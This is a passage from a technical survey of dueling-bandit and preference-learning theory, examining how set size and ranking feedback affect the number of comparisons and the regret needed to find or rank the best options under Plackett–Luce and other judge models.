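However, the formula is too optimistic for pools that mix weak options with a strong rival. For the second pool in the earlier table, Θ/k falls from 0.95 for pairs to 0.198 for sets of ten, which suggests that every part of the search, including choosing between the top two options, needs nearly five times fewer replies. But each reply contains at most one comparison between those two, however large the set. In the same paper, Saha and Gopalan prove a lower bound in which choosing between the top two contributes 0.9/0.1² = 90, before a factor of ln(1/δ),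 for every k. Larger sets therefore help eliminate the 98 weak options in this pool, but they do not help choose between the top two.

If the number of rounds is fixed in advance and the aim is to minimize the chance of a wrong answer, the set size k again makes little difference in the worst case. Saha and Gopalan's lower bound on the error probability does not depend on k. Their algorithm divides the rounds evenly among groups of options and keeps the top half of each group, and its guarantee gets somewhat weaker as k grows.

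### What happened in simulations

Saha and Gopalan tested PAC-Wrapper on eight sets of weights, mostly comparing five options at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared it with Divide-and-Battle, their earlier algorithm, which keeps the winner of each group. As they lowered the tolerance ε, the number of rounds Divide-and-Battle needed kept rising in proportion to 1/ε². For PAC-Wrapper, the number levelled off once ε was smaller than the gap between the best option and its closest rival, because the algorithm had by then separated the two. In a pool with four tiers of weights, the weaker tiers were eliminated earlier. These results confirm that PAC-Wrapper adapts to easy pools, but they do not show how much larger sets help, because the comparisons did not vary k, the number of options compared at once.

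Ren and colleagues varied the set size in experiments on ten options with random weights between 0.1 and 1. They set ε and δ to 0.05 and averaged over 100 trials. The number of rounds fell as the sets grew, both for finding the top options and for ranking them all. This is compatible with their lower bound, which allows any saving by a constant factor.

The constant can be large for a particular algorithm. Ren and colleagues' method draws its comparison sets at random and counts how often each option wins. The number of rounds in its guarantee is proportional to 1/α², where α is a safety parameter. In the simulated pools, the largest α that the theory allows is 0.023 for pairs and 0.118 for sets of ten, so using sets of ten reduces the 1/α² factor about 27-fold. Random pairs are probably inefficient here because two strong options both beat most of their opponents and end up with similar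 win counts. In a larger set, they are more likely to face strong competition. A method that chose its pairs more carefully would gain less from larger sets.

Methods designed for pairs can also perform badly on larger sets. Ren and colleagues compared their method with an existing one, Borda Ranking, which was slightly better at ranking options from pairs but much worse with sets of five. They found a similar pattern in real rankings of four films from the Netflix Prize data. The two methods were close when the learner compared two films at a time, but their method was clearly better when the learner compared all four.

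### Later results for pairs

Theorists have since improved the guarantees for pairs, which makes them harder for larger sets to beat. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal* multiplies two logarithms together, whereas *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) has a sum. The algorithm in that paper finds the exact best option in an expected number of comparisons of order

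sum over the other options of (1/Δᵢ²)(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/Δᵢ))

For δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01, the logarithms add up to about 4.5, while the corresponding product in the guarantee for PAC-Wrapper with pairs is about 17.

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) drops the Plackett–Luce assumption and looks for the option that beats every other one more than half the time. To rule out an option, the learner needs only one rival that clearly beats it, and that rival need not be the best option. The bounds therefore separate the comparisons needed to find such a rival from those needed to confirm that it wins. If s of the n options beat option i by a clear margin, a randomly chosen opponent is one of them with probability about s/n, so the search takes about n/s attempts. The number of comparisons needed to confirm the win depends only on the margin.

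## How much is gained when a ranking is reported?

If the judge names the best m options in order instead of only the winner, the learner needs roughly m times fewer rounds. Saha and Gopalan prove that finding a near-best option under the Plackett–Luce model takes at least on the order of

(n/(mε²)) ln(1/δ)

rounds, and their algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of this. With 100 options, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05, winner feedback requires about 30,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Ten reported places cut this to about 3,000.

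The set size k matters here mainly because m cannot exceed it. A ranking of the top ten options from a set of fifty is about as useful as a ranking of the top ten from a set of a hundred.

### Why each place counts as a fresh draw

The proof adapts the one for winner feedback, in which the learner must distinguish the original pool from altered pools where one ordinary option, a, is made the best. For every a, the replies must still accumulate a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 2.1.

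By the chain rule, the divergence for a ranking is the sum of the divergences for its successive picks, each averaged over the picks that came before. The first pick adds at most (1/k)(R − 1/R)², where R = 1.5 is again the ratio of the best weight to the ordinary weight. The second pick adds nothing if a was picked first, because the remaining options have the same relative weights in both pools. Otherwise, a is one of k − 1 remaining options, and the second pick adds at most (1/(k − 1))(R − 1/R)².

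In a set of ten, the limit therefore rises from 1/10 to 1/9 of (R − 1/R)², but a is still available only about 9/10 of the time. The average is 1/10 again. For the third pick, the limit is 1/8 and a is available about 8/10 of the time. Every place has the same allowance, so m places add at most

(m/k)(R − 1/R)²

for each option in the set. The fraction m/k is also the chance that an ordinary option makes the list.

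Summed over the whole set, one round adds at most about 0.69m. With ten reported places, the minimum number of rounds in this example falls from about 300 to 30. As with Fisher information, the last few places in a full ranking add a little less. A more exact calculation for sets of ten gives a minimum of 43 rounds when the full ranking is reported, compared with 336 when only the winner is reported.

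### How the algorithms use the extra places

Trace-the-Best, which tests a reference option against one group after another, needs only small changes to use a ranking. After each round, it breaks the ranking into pairs. Its challenger is the option that beats the most others head to head. When m places are reported, it shows each group for only 1/m as many rounds. With 100 options, sets of ten and five reported places, a group takes about 3,300 rounds instead of 16,600, and the whole search takes about 36,500 instead of 182,000.

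Fewer rounds are enough because the judge fills several places in each one. Over those 3,300 rounds, the judge fills about 16,600 places, so at least one of the ten options must appear in at least 1,659 of the lists. A listed option has a known result against every other member of the set, including the reference, so the learner has as many comparisons to work with as it had under winner feedback.

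Pairwise comparisons taken from a ranked list are as reliable as direct ones. Pairs from the same list overlap, but any two options meet at most once per list, so all the results for one pair come from separate rounds. A pair yields no result when neither option makes the list, but this does not bias the recorded results. In the race between clocks, whether the list includes at least one of A and B depends on when the earlier of their two clocks rings. With exponential waiting times, that moment is independent of which clock rings first, so A still wins 60% of its recorded comparisons with B.

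The guarantee for Trace-the-Best contains ln(n/δ), while the lower bound contains ln(1/δ). Divide-and-Battle narrows this gap by replacing ln(n/δ) with ln(k/δ). Halving-Battle closes the gap for winner feedback, but it does not work for ranking feedback because it eventually needs sets smaller than m.

Ranking the whole pool also takes fewer rounds, by the same factor. Saha and Gopalan show that it takes on the order of (n/(mε²)) ln(n/δ) rounds, so reporting ten places reduces the earlier figure of 76,000 rounds to 7,600. When the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the bounds in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal* on the probability of a wrong answer depend on the number of rounds only through its product with m, so a hundred rounds with ten reported places are roughly as good as a thousand with only the winner reported.

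An algorithm gets this benefit only if it uses the order of the list as well as the names on it. Score-and-Rank, one of Saha and Gopalan's two algorithms for ranking the whole pool, ignores the order. It estimates an option's weight relative to the reference from how often each of the two appears on the list. This works with winner feedback, where only the winner is listed, but with longer lists it understates the differences. Suppose a judge with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C names the top two. A appears on 85% of the lists and C on 42%, a ratio of about 2 instead of 3. With full rankings, every option is on every list, so the estimate is useless. Beat-the-Pivot avoids the problem by breaking the lists into pairs.

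The simulations agree with the theory. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal*, PAC-Wrapper needed about half as many rounds each time the number of reported places doubled. This held in four pools, with results averaged over 50 runs.

Saha and Gopalan also tested Beat-the-Pivot on two ranking tasks. In one, the judge saw all 20 options at once, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/20. In the other, the judge saw 45 of 50 options at a time, with weights that fell in steps of 0.02. They measured error as the share of pairs in the wrong order, ignoring pairs whose weights differed by 0.01 or less. For a given number of rounds, the error fell as the reported lists grew longer, over a range of 2 to 40 places. However, the simulated judges followed the Plackett–Luce model at every place in the list. A person who ranks the top few options carefully and the rest carelessly would produce a smaller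 gain.

### The limit set by showing every option

A learner cannot rule out an option it has never shown, so it needs at least n/k rounds to show n options in sets of k, however much the judge reports about each set. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal* gives a minimum of order (n/k) ln(1/δ). The logarithmic factor is there because options must be shown repeatedly, since one slightly better than the current favourite would still lose to it nearly half the time. With 100 options, sets of ten and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 30 rounds, ignoring constants.

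This limit has no effect when the options are close. Since m is at most k, the main bound of n/(mε²) is at least n/(kε²), which is 100 times n/k when ε is 0.1.

The limit matters when most of the options are weak. If the learner must find the exact best option, and its weight is 1, the lower bound is the larger of the minimum above and

(1/m) × (sum over the other options of wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ)²) × ln(1/δ)

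The result below is for 100 options in sets of ten, when the 99 rivals all have equal weight. A full ranking counts as nine places.

| Weight of each rival | Winner only | Full ranking | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 0.3 | 180 | 30 | 6-fold |
| 0.9 | 26,700 | 3,000 | 9-fold |

In the first pool, the best option beats any rival 99% of the time, and the need to show every option determines the bound even when only the winner is reported. In the second, the best option wins 77% of the time, and the bound stops falling after about six reported places, while the guarantee for PAC-Wrapper stops improving after about two. In the third, every additional place helps. A learner with many weak options to eliminate therefore gains more from larger sets than from longer rankings.

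### Learning from rankings collected in advance

In many applications the rankings already exist, so the learner cannot choose which sets of options the judges see. The usual task is then to estimate the weight of every option in the pool, rather than to find the best one.

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the collected rankings most probable. The probability of the rankings is the product of the probabilities of the individual picks. Hajek and colleagues point out that the logarithm of this product is a concave function of the log-weights. Any local maximum is therefore also a global one, so simple hill-climbing methods find the best fit. At the best fit, the number of picks that the model predicts for each option equals the number the judges gave it.

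The sets must overlap for this to work. If some judges rank only options 1 to 50 and the rest rank only options 51 to 100, no amount of data will show how the two groups compare. Hajek and colleagues describe the data as a network in which a link joins any two options that appeared in the same set. Their error bounds get worse as the network becomes less well connected. They also prove that random sets come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible arrangement, so an organizer who can choose the sets doesn't need an elaborate design.

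Maximum likelihood becomes much harder to compute when the replies are incomplete. Suppose a judge says which option is in tenth place and which nine are above it, but does not order the nine. Calculating the probability of this reply directly requires adding up the probabilities of 9! = 362,880 possible orders. According to *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), the number of terms can grow faster than exponentially with the size of the set. Rank-breaking avoids this sum, which is a major reason for using it on incomplete rankings.

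### When broken pairs mislead

However, careless rank-breaking gives wrong answers when rankings are incomplete. Suppose the judge with weights 3, 2 and 1 sees A, B and C in 600 rounds and names only the worst option. On average, A comes last in 90 rounds, B in 160 and C in 350. Each reply implies that the other two options beat the one named. The learner therefore records 160 wins for A over B and 90 for B over A, which suggests that A beats B 64% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Fitting weights to all the pairs gives about 3.9, 2.2 and 1, and more data would not correct this error.

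The clocks explain the bias. The worst option is the one whose clock rings last, so a reply reveals the order of A and B only if one of their clocks rings after C's. Such a late ring is more likely to be B's, because B's clock is slower. The records therefore overrepresent rounds in which B lost to A. With winner feedback, the learner observes the first ring, and the time of that ring is independent of which clock rang.

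Leaving out some pairs can also cause bias, even when the rankings are complete. An analyst might keep only neighbouring pairs, first against second and second against third, to reduce the overlap. With the same judge, A would then win 58% of its recorded comparisons with B and 69% of those with C, instead of 60% and 75%.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out which forms of rank-breaking are consistent, meaning that the estimates converge to the truth as the data accumulate. As Khetan and Oh explain it, an analyst who counts a win for the option in some place over any lower option must also count its wins over all the lower options, with equal weight. The pairs then represent a complete pick, with the chosen option beating everything that was still available. Full rankings and top-m lists pass this test if the analyst keeps all their pairs. (The rule is about selecting pairs by their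 places in the ranking. It is also safe to select pairs of options before looking at the ranking, as Hajek and colleagues do in one of their methods.)

For incomplete rankings, Khetan and Oh look for options that they call separators. An option is a separator if the reply shows whether each other option ranks above or below it, and at least one ranks below. In their six-option example, the judge puts a first, e fifth and f last. Options b, c and d come in between, and the only known order among them is that b beats c.

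This reply implies 13 pairs. The separators are a and e, so the analyst keeps a's five wins and e's win over f, and discards the other seven pairs. One of the discarded pairs, b over e, correctly describes this judge's order, but counting it would still distort the estimates, for the same reason that naming the worst option distorts them.

To avoid bias, all the pairs from one separator must have the same weight, but different separators can have different weights. Khetan and Oh use this freedom to reduce random error and to correct for sets of very different sizes. Hajek and colleagues similarly divide the weight of each pair by k − 1, so that a ranking of k options counts in proportion to k.

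### How the error depends on the size of the set

Hajek and colleagues assume that the judges rank every set in full. For T rankings of k options each, with the sets drawn at random, they show that the squared error in the log-weights, summed over all n options, is at most of order

n² ln n/(Tk)

This holds for maximum likelihood and for estimates from rank-broken pairs. They also prove that no method can do better than n²/(Tk), up to a constant, so breaking full rankings into pairs loses little accuracy.

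The formula is easier to interpret for a single option, which appears in Tk/n rankings on average and has a squared error roughly proportional to n/(Tk). With T fixed, each option appears five times as often in rankings of ten as in pairs. The actual gain is larger because each appearance in a long ranking is more informative than one in a pair.

For example, with 100 equally good options and 1,000 rounds, the lowest possible standard error for an option's log-weight is about 0.44 with pairs and 0.12 with full rankings of ten, according to Hajek and colleagues' version of the Cramér–Rao bound. A learner would need about 14,000 pairs to match the 1,000 rankings. If the judges named only the best of each ten, the same kind of calculation gives a standard error of about 0.33, which is closer to the figure for pairs than to the figure for full rankings.

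The need to show every option applies to these batches too. Hajek and colleagues prove that reliable estimates require the total number of appearances, Tk, to be at least of order n, and that n ln n is enough. For 1,000 options, n ln n is about 6,900, which is about 690 rankings of ten or 3,450 pairs, ignoring constants. Larger sets require fewer rounds, but judges look at the same number of options in total.

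The constants in these guarantees are very pessimistic when the options differ a lot. If the log-weights lie between −b and b, the bound on the error of maximum likelihood includes a factor of e^(4b). At b = 2, the wider spread in Hajek and colleagues' simulations, this factor is about 3,000. The simulated error depended much less on b, so the factor probably comes more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of the problem.

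Jang, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of M-wise Data for Top-K Ranking*, studied the narrower task of identifying the top options from a fixed batch. They also assumed that judges rank each set in full, and found that the number of rankings needed is inversely proportional to the size of the set.

These results are consistent with the finding that larger sets barely help, because that finding applies to judges who name only the winner. A full ranking gives the places of all k options, so we would expect a saving in proportion to k, based on Saha and Gopalan's factor of m.

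## Does the answer change if the judge errs in another way?

The answer can change a great deal. The finding that larger sets barely help when the judge names only a winner depends on the Plackett–Luce model, in which the best option wins less often as nearly equal rivals are added. If the best option has a weight of 1.1 and each rival has a weight of 1, the best option wins 52% of the time in a pair, 14% in a set of eight and 2% in a set of fifty.

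*Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies a different judge, who names the best option with probability 1 − ν regardless of how many options are in the set or how close they are. With ν = 0.1, this judge is right 90% of the time, whether the set has two options or fifty. This makes large sets very useful. If the judge never errs, a learner can find the best of 100 options by keeping the winner of each round and comparing it with new options. This takes 99 rounds with pairs, 11 with sets of ten and three with sets of fifty.

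### Searching a continuous space

Saha and colleagues apply this judge to a harder search, in which the options are points in a continuous space instead of entries on a list. For example, each option could be a setting of a machine with d dials. Every setting has a loss, and the judge cannot measure losses but can compare those of two settings. The learner must find a setting whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so moving downhill never leads to a low point that isn't the lowest. It is also smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually, so the surface around any setting is almost a tilted plane.

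With pairs, the learner picks a random direction u and compares w + γu with w − γu, where w is the current setting and γ is a small distance. The answer shows which way is downhill along u, and the learner steps that way. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the steepest descent, so most of each step is wasted. The learner needs on the order of d/ε rounds.

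One winner can reveal several slopes if the learner arranges the set properly. With eight settings, the method works like this:

1. Pick three random directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃.
2. Form the eight settings w ± γu₁ ± γu₂ ± γu₃, one for each combination of signs. These are the corners of a slanted box around w.
3. Ask the judge for the best corner. Suppose it is the one with signs +, −, +.
4. Look at its three neighbours, the corners that differ from it in one sign. The winner beat all three, so the loss falls along +u₁, −u₂ and +u₃.
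5. Average these three signed directions and take a step along the average, which points from w towards the winning corner.

The winner also beat four other corners, but those results add almost nothing, because on a tilted plane the three signs already determine which corner is lowest. There are eight possible replies and eight possible sign patterns, so the reply carries the full 3 bits. In general, a winner from k settings gives log₂ k signs, rounded down.

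Averaging helps because the signed directions share a downhill part and otherwise point in unrelated directions. With s signs, the downhill part of the average stays the same while the squared length of the random part falls to 1/s of what it was. The learner can then take longer steps, and the number of rounds falls by a factor of s. Once s reaches d, the random part is no larger than the downhill part, and further signs bring little. The number of rounds is therefore of order

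d / (min(log₂ k, d) × ε)

Saha and colleagues also let the learner ask about k separate pairs at the same time. Each pair supplies its own sign, so the number of batches is of order d/(min(k, d) × ε). Up to d pairs, the total number of answers stays the same, so batching saves waiting time but not the judge's work. Here is how many signs the learner gets from the same number of settings under the two arrangements:

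| Settings shown | Judge names one winner | Judge compares separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 64 | 6 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 512 |

A winner from eight settings does nearly as much as four separate answers. After that, each extra sign requires a set twice as large.

Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, analyse settings scattered at random around w, with an error-free judge who ranks the top m. Their bound on the noise in each step contains terms of order d/(km) and d/m. Ranking more settings shrinks both terms, but if the judge names only the winner, a larger set doesn't shrink the second term. The bound is probably too pessimistic in that case, since the best of many random settings tends to lie further downhill than the best of a few.

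### How much better could a learner do?

For a judge who never errs, Saha and colleagues prove that a larger set can reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of log k when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate. They count the places where the minimum could be. A reply with k possible values divides these places into at most k groups, and an adversary can always give the reply that leaves the largest group, so at least 1/k of the places remain after each round.

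For example, a ball of radius 1 in 32 dimensions has room for at least 100³² points that are 0.01 apart. Identifying one of them takes about 213 bits, so the learner needs at least 213 pairs, 71 sets of eight or 22 sets of 1,024. A batch of k pairs has 2ᵏ possible replies, so by the same argument, batches can save at most a factor of k. The algorithms for strongly convex losses match these limits in their dependence on d, k and ε.

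In simulations with 32 dimensions, convergence was fastest with batches of six pairs, slower with winners from sets of six, and slowest with single pairs. A set of six yields only two signs, because six options can cover a box with four corners but not one with eight. When Saha and colleagues varied the batch and set sizes, convergence speed rose in proportion to batch size but only logarithmically with set size.

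For losses that are smooth and convex but not strongly convex, they left open whether d/ε was the best possible rate for pairs. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, improve the rate to about d/√ε comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, and show that this is close to the minimum over a wide range of tolerances. An automated research system described in *LongTails* (2026) found a similar method at about the same time.

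This improvement is much larger than any feasible increase in set size could give. If the tolerance is one ten-thousandth of the natural scale of the problem, the new method reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The older method would need sets of 2¹⁰⁰ settings to get the same reduction. The new method could probably be combined with larger sets, though. When d is large, it uses most of its comparisons to find the signs of slopes, and one winner from eight corners could give three of those signs.

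### Can a judge be equally reliable about every set?

Saha and colleagues' judge has to stay reliable as the options get closer together and as the set gets larger. The first requirement is a strong assumption even for pairs. The proof places the compared settings extremely close together so that the surface looks like a plane. If the loss is the squared distance from the best setting, with 32 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01, their distance from w is about a billionth of the starting distance. Tang and colleagues, who used human rankings to improve computer-generated images, warn that people struggle to rank almost identical images and advise keeping the differences large enough to see.

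In *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) let the judge's reliability depend on the difference in loss. For small differences, the judge's advantage over a coin toss is proportional to the difference raised to a power p, with p = 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. For smooth convex losses, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ᵖ rounds to reach a tolerance of ε, so when p = 1, a tolerance ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many rounds. With fixed reliability, even the older method for pairs needs only ten times as many. If the loss is also strongly convex, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε²ᵖ rounds, or 100 times as many for a tolerance ten times smaller when p = 1.

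When the judge's reliability is fixed, the learner can correct errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The number of repeats needed is proportional to 1/(0.5 − ν)², so a judge with ν = 0.4 requires 16 times as many as one with ν = 0.1. Richtárik and Mahran point out that their guarantee for noisy judges, which also relies on majority votes, fails if reliability approaches 50% as the two losses get closer.

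The judge's accuracy may also depend on the size of the set. Suppose a judge finds the best option by mentally running a knockout tournament, and decides each contest correctly 90% of the time. The best of eight options has to win three contests, so the judge names it only 73% of the time. By the formula above, the learner then needs about three times as many repeats as with pairs, which cancels the gain from getting three signs at once. A learner that took a majority vote on each sign separately, instead of on the whole reply, would avoid much of this loss.

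Even a Plackett–Luce judge can reveal the signs of several slopes at once if the learner places the eight settings at the corners of a cube. Suppose each setting's log-weight is minus its loss, and the loss surface is a tilted plane. Each corner's probability of winning is then the product of three Bradley–Terry probabilities, one for each direction. If the downhill side would win 60% of the time in each of the three pairs, the best corner wins 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. Each sign is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, so one winner gives as much information as three separate comparisons. The earlier limit of two comparisons does not apply because the eight losses depend on only three unknown slopes.

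However, the corners of the box are about √3 times as far from w as the two settings in a pair, so Saha and colleagues' algorithm shortens the three directions to compensate. This doesn't affect a judge with fixed reliability, but with a Plackett–Luce judge, each sign then provides about a third as much information, and the gain disappears. With a noisy judge, the benefit of a larger set therefore depends on how different the learner can make the options.

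### Other kinds of random error

A random utility judge, who adds a random error to each option's true value, need not follow Plackett–Luce. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) covers errors with Gumbel, exponential, uniform and normal distributions, as well as particular gamma and Weibull distributions. For all of these, its algorithm uses only winners to find an option whose true value is within ε of the best. It takes on the order of (n/ε²) ln(k/δ) rounds, a guarantee that does not improve with k.

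Most of these judges violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the ratio of wins between two options depends on what else is in the set. Saha and Gopalan show that the better option still wins more often in every set, by a margin that depends on the difference in true value. For example, with standard exponential errors, an option whose value is 0.1 higher than a rival's wins at least 1.1 times as often, whatever the other options are. This is enough for a rank-breaking algorithm to work.

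They also prove a lower bound of order (n/ε²) ln(1/δ), which again does not depend on k. But the proof uses only Plackett–Luce judges, so it shows that no learner can beat this bound for every judge in the class. Larger sets could still help with a particular kind of error, and a direct calculation suggests that they can. The table gives the probability that the best option wins when all its rivals are equally good. In each row, the errors are scaled so that the best option wins about 60% of pairwise comparisons.

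| Judge's errors | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Plackett–Luce) | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Normal | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Uniform | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Fixed reliability | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| *Picking at random* | 50% | 10% | 2% |

In a large set, the winner is usually an option with a lucky error, so the upper tail of the error distribution matters most. Gumbel errors have a long upper tail, so the luckiest rival is often far ahead of the rest, and a small real advantage seldom changes the result. Normal errors have a thinner tail, so the leading options are closer together and a small advantage decides the result more often. Uniform errors have a hard upper limit, so if the rivals are all equally good, the best option can get a score that none of them can reach.

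When errors are normal and the options are nearly equal, a winner from a set of ten carries as much Fisher information as 4.1 pairwise comparisons by the same judge, and a winner from a set of fifty carries as much as 8.1. Under Plackett–Luce, the figures are 1.8 and just under 2. With normal errors, the information keeps growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set size, k. The strict limit on the information in a winner therefore depends on the tail of the Gumbel distribution.

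The benefit of rankings is less sensitive to the type of error. Saha and Gopalan prove that, for all the error distributions they cover, having the judge report the top m options reduces the guaranteed number of rounds by a factor of m. They treat a ranking as a series of separate choices, with new errors for each place. With Gumbel errors, these rankings have the same probabilities as those of a judge who forms one impression of each option and sorts the options by it. With other errors the probabilities differ, so the theorem does not strictly cover a judge who ranks this way.

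### Assuming only that the best option wins most often

An even weaker assumption about the judge is that there is a generalised Condorcet winner, an option that wins more often than any other in every set that contains it. In *Choice Bandits*, Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal show that every random utility model has one if the errors are independent and identically distributed and a single option has the highest true value. The assumption also allows many judges that do not fit any such model.

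Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits*, study how many rounds it takes to find this option. The answer depends on h, the lead in winning probability that the most frequent winner has over the runner-up. If some option leads by at least h in every set, the number of rounds is of order

(n/(kh²)) ln(1/δ)

up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better in the worst case. The saving is proportional to k because the number of rounds needed to find the leader of one set does not depend on the size of the set. An inequality due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz limits how far all the observed shares of wins can stray from the true probabilities at once. It guarantees that 8 ln(4/δ)/h² rounds are enough, or about 880 when h = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. Haddenhorst and colleagues' algorithm keeps the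 leader, brings in k − 1 new options and repeats, so each set eliminates k − 1 options at about the same cost.

However, the lead may itself shrink as the set grows. Suppose the best of 100 options has a weight of 1.5 and the others each have a weight of 1. Under Plackett–Luce, the lead is 0.2 in a pair, 0.048 in a set of ten and 0.0099 in a set of fifty. If the learner knows that the judge follows Plackett–Luce, the formula gains a factor of 1/k + h, which roughly cancels the effect of the shrinking lead. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of rounds are:

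| Situation | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2 in every set | 1,250 | 250 | 50 |
| Plackett–Luce leads, learner knows the model | 875 | 651 | 610 |
| Plackett–Luce leads, learner knows only that a lead exists | 1,250 | 4,410 | 20,400 |

A judge with fixed reliability belongs in the first row, where larger sets save a factor of k. In the second row, they save at most a constant factor, as in the earlier theorems. In the third, larger sets hurt in the worst case, because the learner must detect a lead that shrinks as the sets grow and cannot combine results from different sets.

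These bounds are a poor guide to the actual number of rounds. Haddenhorst and colleagues simulated a Plackett–Luce judge with five options, with weights from 1 down to 0.2. Their algorithm needed about 44,000 rounds with sets of three and 32,000 with sets of four. PAC-Wrapper, which Saha and Gopalan designed for such judges, needed about 1.6 billion and 264 million rounds, respectively. Both algorithms found the best option in all ten runs.

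Agarwal and colleagues instead study regret, summed over the options shown. They prove that in the worst case it must grow at least in proportion to n ln T, and their algorithm achieves this rate once T is large. Neither bound contains the set size k, but k affects the guarantee through the smallest relative lead. A relative lead is the difference between the best option's winning probability and a rival's, divided by their sum. The learner may show any set of up to k options, so raising k adds sets to the minimum, which can lower it but never raise it, and the guarantee therefore never improves with k.

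The algorithm itself sometimes does better with larger sets. In one of the simulated models, the best of 100 options wins 51% of the time in every set, and the others share the remaining 49% equally. The best option's relative lead is 2% in a pair but 61% in a set of five. The algorithm had lower regret with sets of five than with pairs in this model and in three of the other seven, including one based on people's sushi rankings and one based on votes in a Dublin election.

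## Does regret fall when more options are shown at once?

Whether regret falls depends on what the judge reports and on whether the learner's loss is averaged or summed over the options shown. If the judge names only a winner and the loss is averaged, showing more options reduces regret by at most a constant factor. If the loss is summed, showing more options can increase regret. Rankings do reduce averaged regret, roughly in proportion to the number of places reported.

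Showing fifty weak options at once uses only one round, but each option adds to the learner's regret. Estimated regret is lowest when the learner shows only the option that looks best so far, but it learns nothing from showing that option alone.

### Averaging the loss or summing it

Suppose A has a weight of 1.5, while B, C and D each have a weight of 1. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so showing one of them adds 0.1 to the regret. The learner needs 100 results for A against each of the others. It can run three separate series of pairs or show all four options together.

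When the learner shows two options at a time, each round gives one result, so it needs 300 rounds. If it shows all four and a Plackett–Luce judge names only the winner, A or B wins 2.5/4.5 of the rounds, or about 56%. The learner therefore needs 180 rounds to expect 100 results comparing A with B, and those rounds also supply the results for C and D. If the judge ranks all four, 100 rounds are enough.

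| What the learner shows | Rounds | Summed regret | Averaged regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| All four, winner only | 180 | 54 | 13.5 |
| All four, full ranking | 100 | 30 | 7.5 |

With winner feedback, showing the set of four gives 80% more regret than showing pairs if regret is the sum of the losses of the options shown, but 10% less if it is their average. The gap widens with larger sets. With A and nine such rivals, showing all ten options gives 4.2 times as much summed regret as pairs, but 16% less averaged regret. A full ranking of four gives the same summed regret as pairs and half the averaged regret.

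Whether to average or sum regret over the options shown depends on the application. If a search engine mixes several ranking methods on a page of fixed length, adding a method gives each of the others less space, so averaging is reasonable. Summing suits the clinical treatments that Sui and colleagues consider.

If every set has exactly k options, multiplying a bound on averaged regret by k gives a bound on summed regret. A guarantee that does not depend on k when regret is averaged therefore grows in proportion to k when regret is summed.

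### Winners and rankings under Plackett–Luce

In *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, Saha and Gopalan study averaged regret with a Plackett–Luce judge. The learner may show one to k options, and it incurs no regret when it shows only the best one. They prove that with winner feedback, regret must eventually grow on the order of n ln T, whatever the value of k. If the judge reports the top m options in order, the rate falls to (n/m) ln T.

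The proof again uses altered pools, in which one ordinary option becomes the best. Suppose the best of 100 options has a weight of 1 and each of its rivals has a weight of 0.8. When a rival appears in a set of s options, the winner's identity adds at most about 0.05/s to the evidence about that rival, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The rival also adds 0.2/s to the averaged regret. A larger set reduces the evidence and the regret by the same factor, so each unit of evidence comes with at least 4 units of regret for every s.

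A learner that settles on the wrong option adds regret in every remaining round, so over T rounds it must reduce the probability of that mistake to about 1/T. This takes about ln T units of evidence for each of the 99 rivals, and each unit adds about 4 to the regret. The minimum regret is therefore about 99 × 4 × ln T, or roughly 5,500 over a million rounds. A learner that always showed an ordinary option would have a regret of 200,000 over the same period.

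The same calculation shows why pairs do better under summed regret. Showing the rival then adds 0.2 to the regret whatever the set's size, while the evidence still shrinks as 0.05/s. With rankings, the evidence is up to m times larger, which divides the minimum averaged regret by m. Under summed regret, a full ranking roughly offsets the loss of evidence in a larger set, as in the four-option example.

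As in the theorems about finding the best option, the proof rounds a factor of (k − 1)/k up to 1, so it does not rule out that very large sets cut averaged regret by about half.

### How MaxMin-UCB chooses its sets

Saha and Gopalan's algorithm for this problem, MaxMin-UCB, achieves the rate of (n/m) ln T. It keeps a record for every pair of options and gives each option the benefit of the doubt:

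1. For each pair, take the share of results that an option has won and add a margin of √(α ln t/r). Here t is the current round, r is the number of results for the pair and α is a constant.
2. List the candidates, which are the options whose share plus margin is above 1/2 against every other option.
3. If only one candidate is left, show it alone.
4. Otherwise, start a set with the favourite from earlier rounds, or with any candidate if there is no favourite. Add m challengers one at a time, each time choosing the option with the best worst-case score against those already in the set.
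5. Show the set, break the judge's ranking into pairs and update the records.

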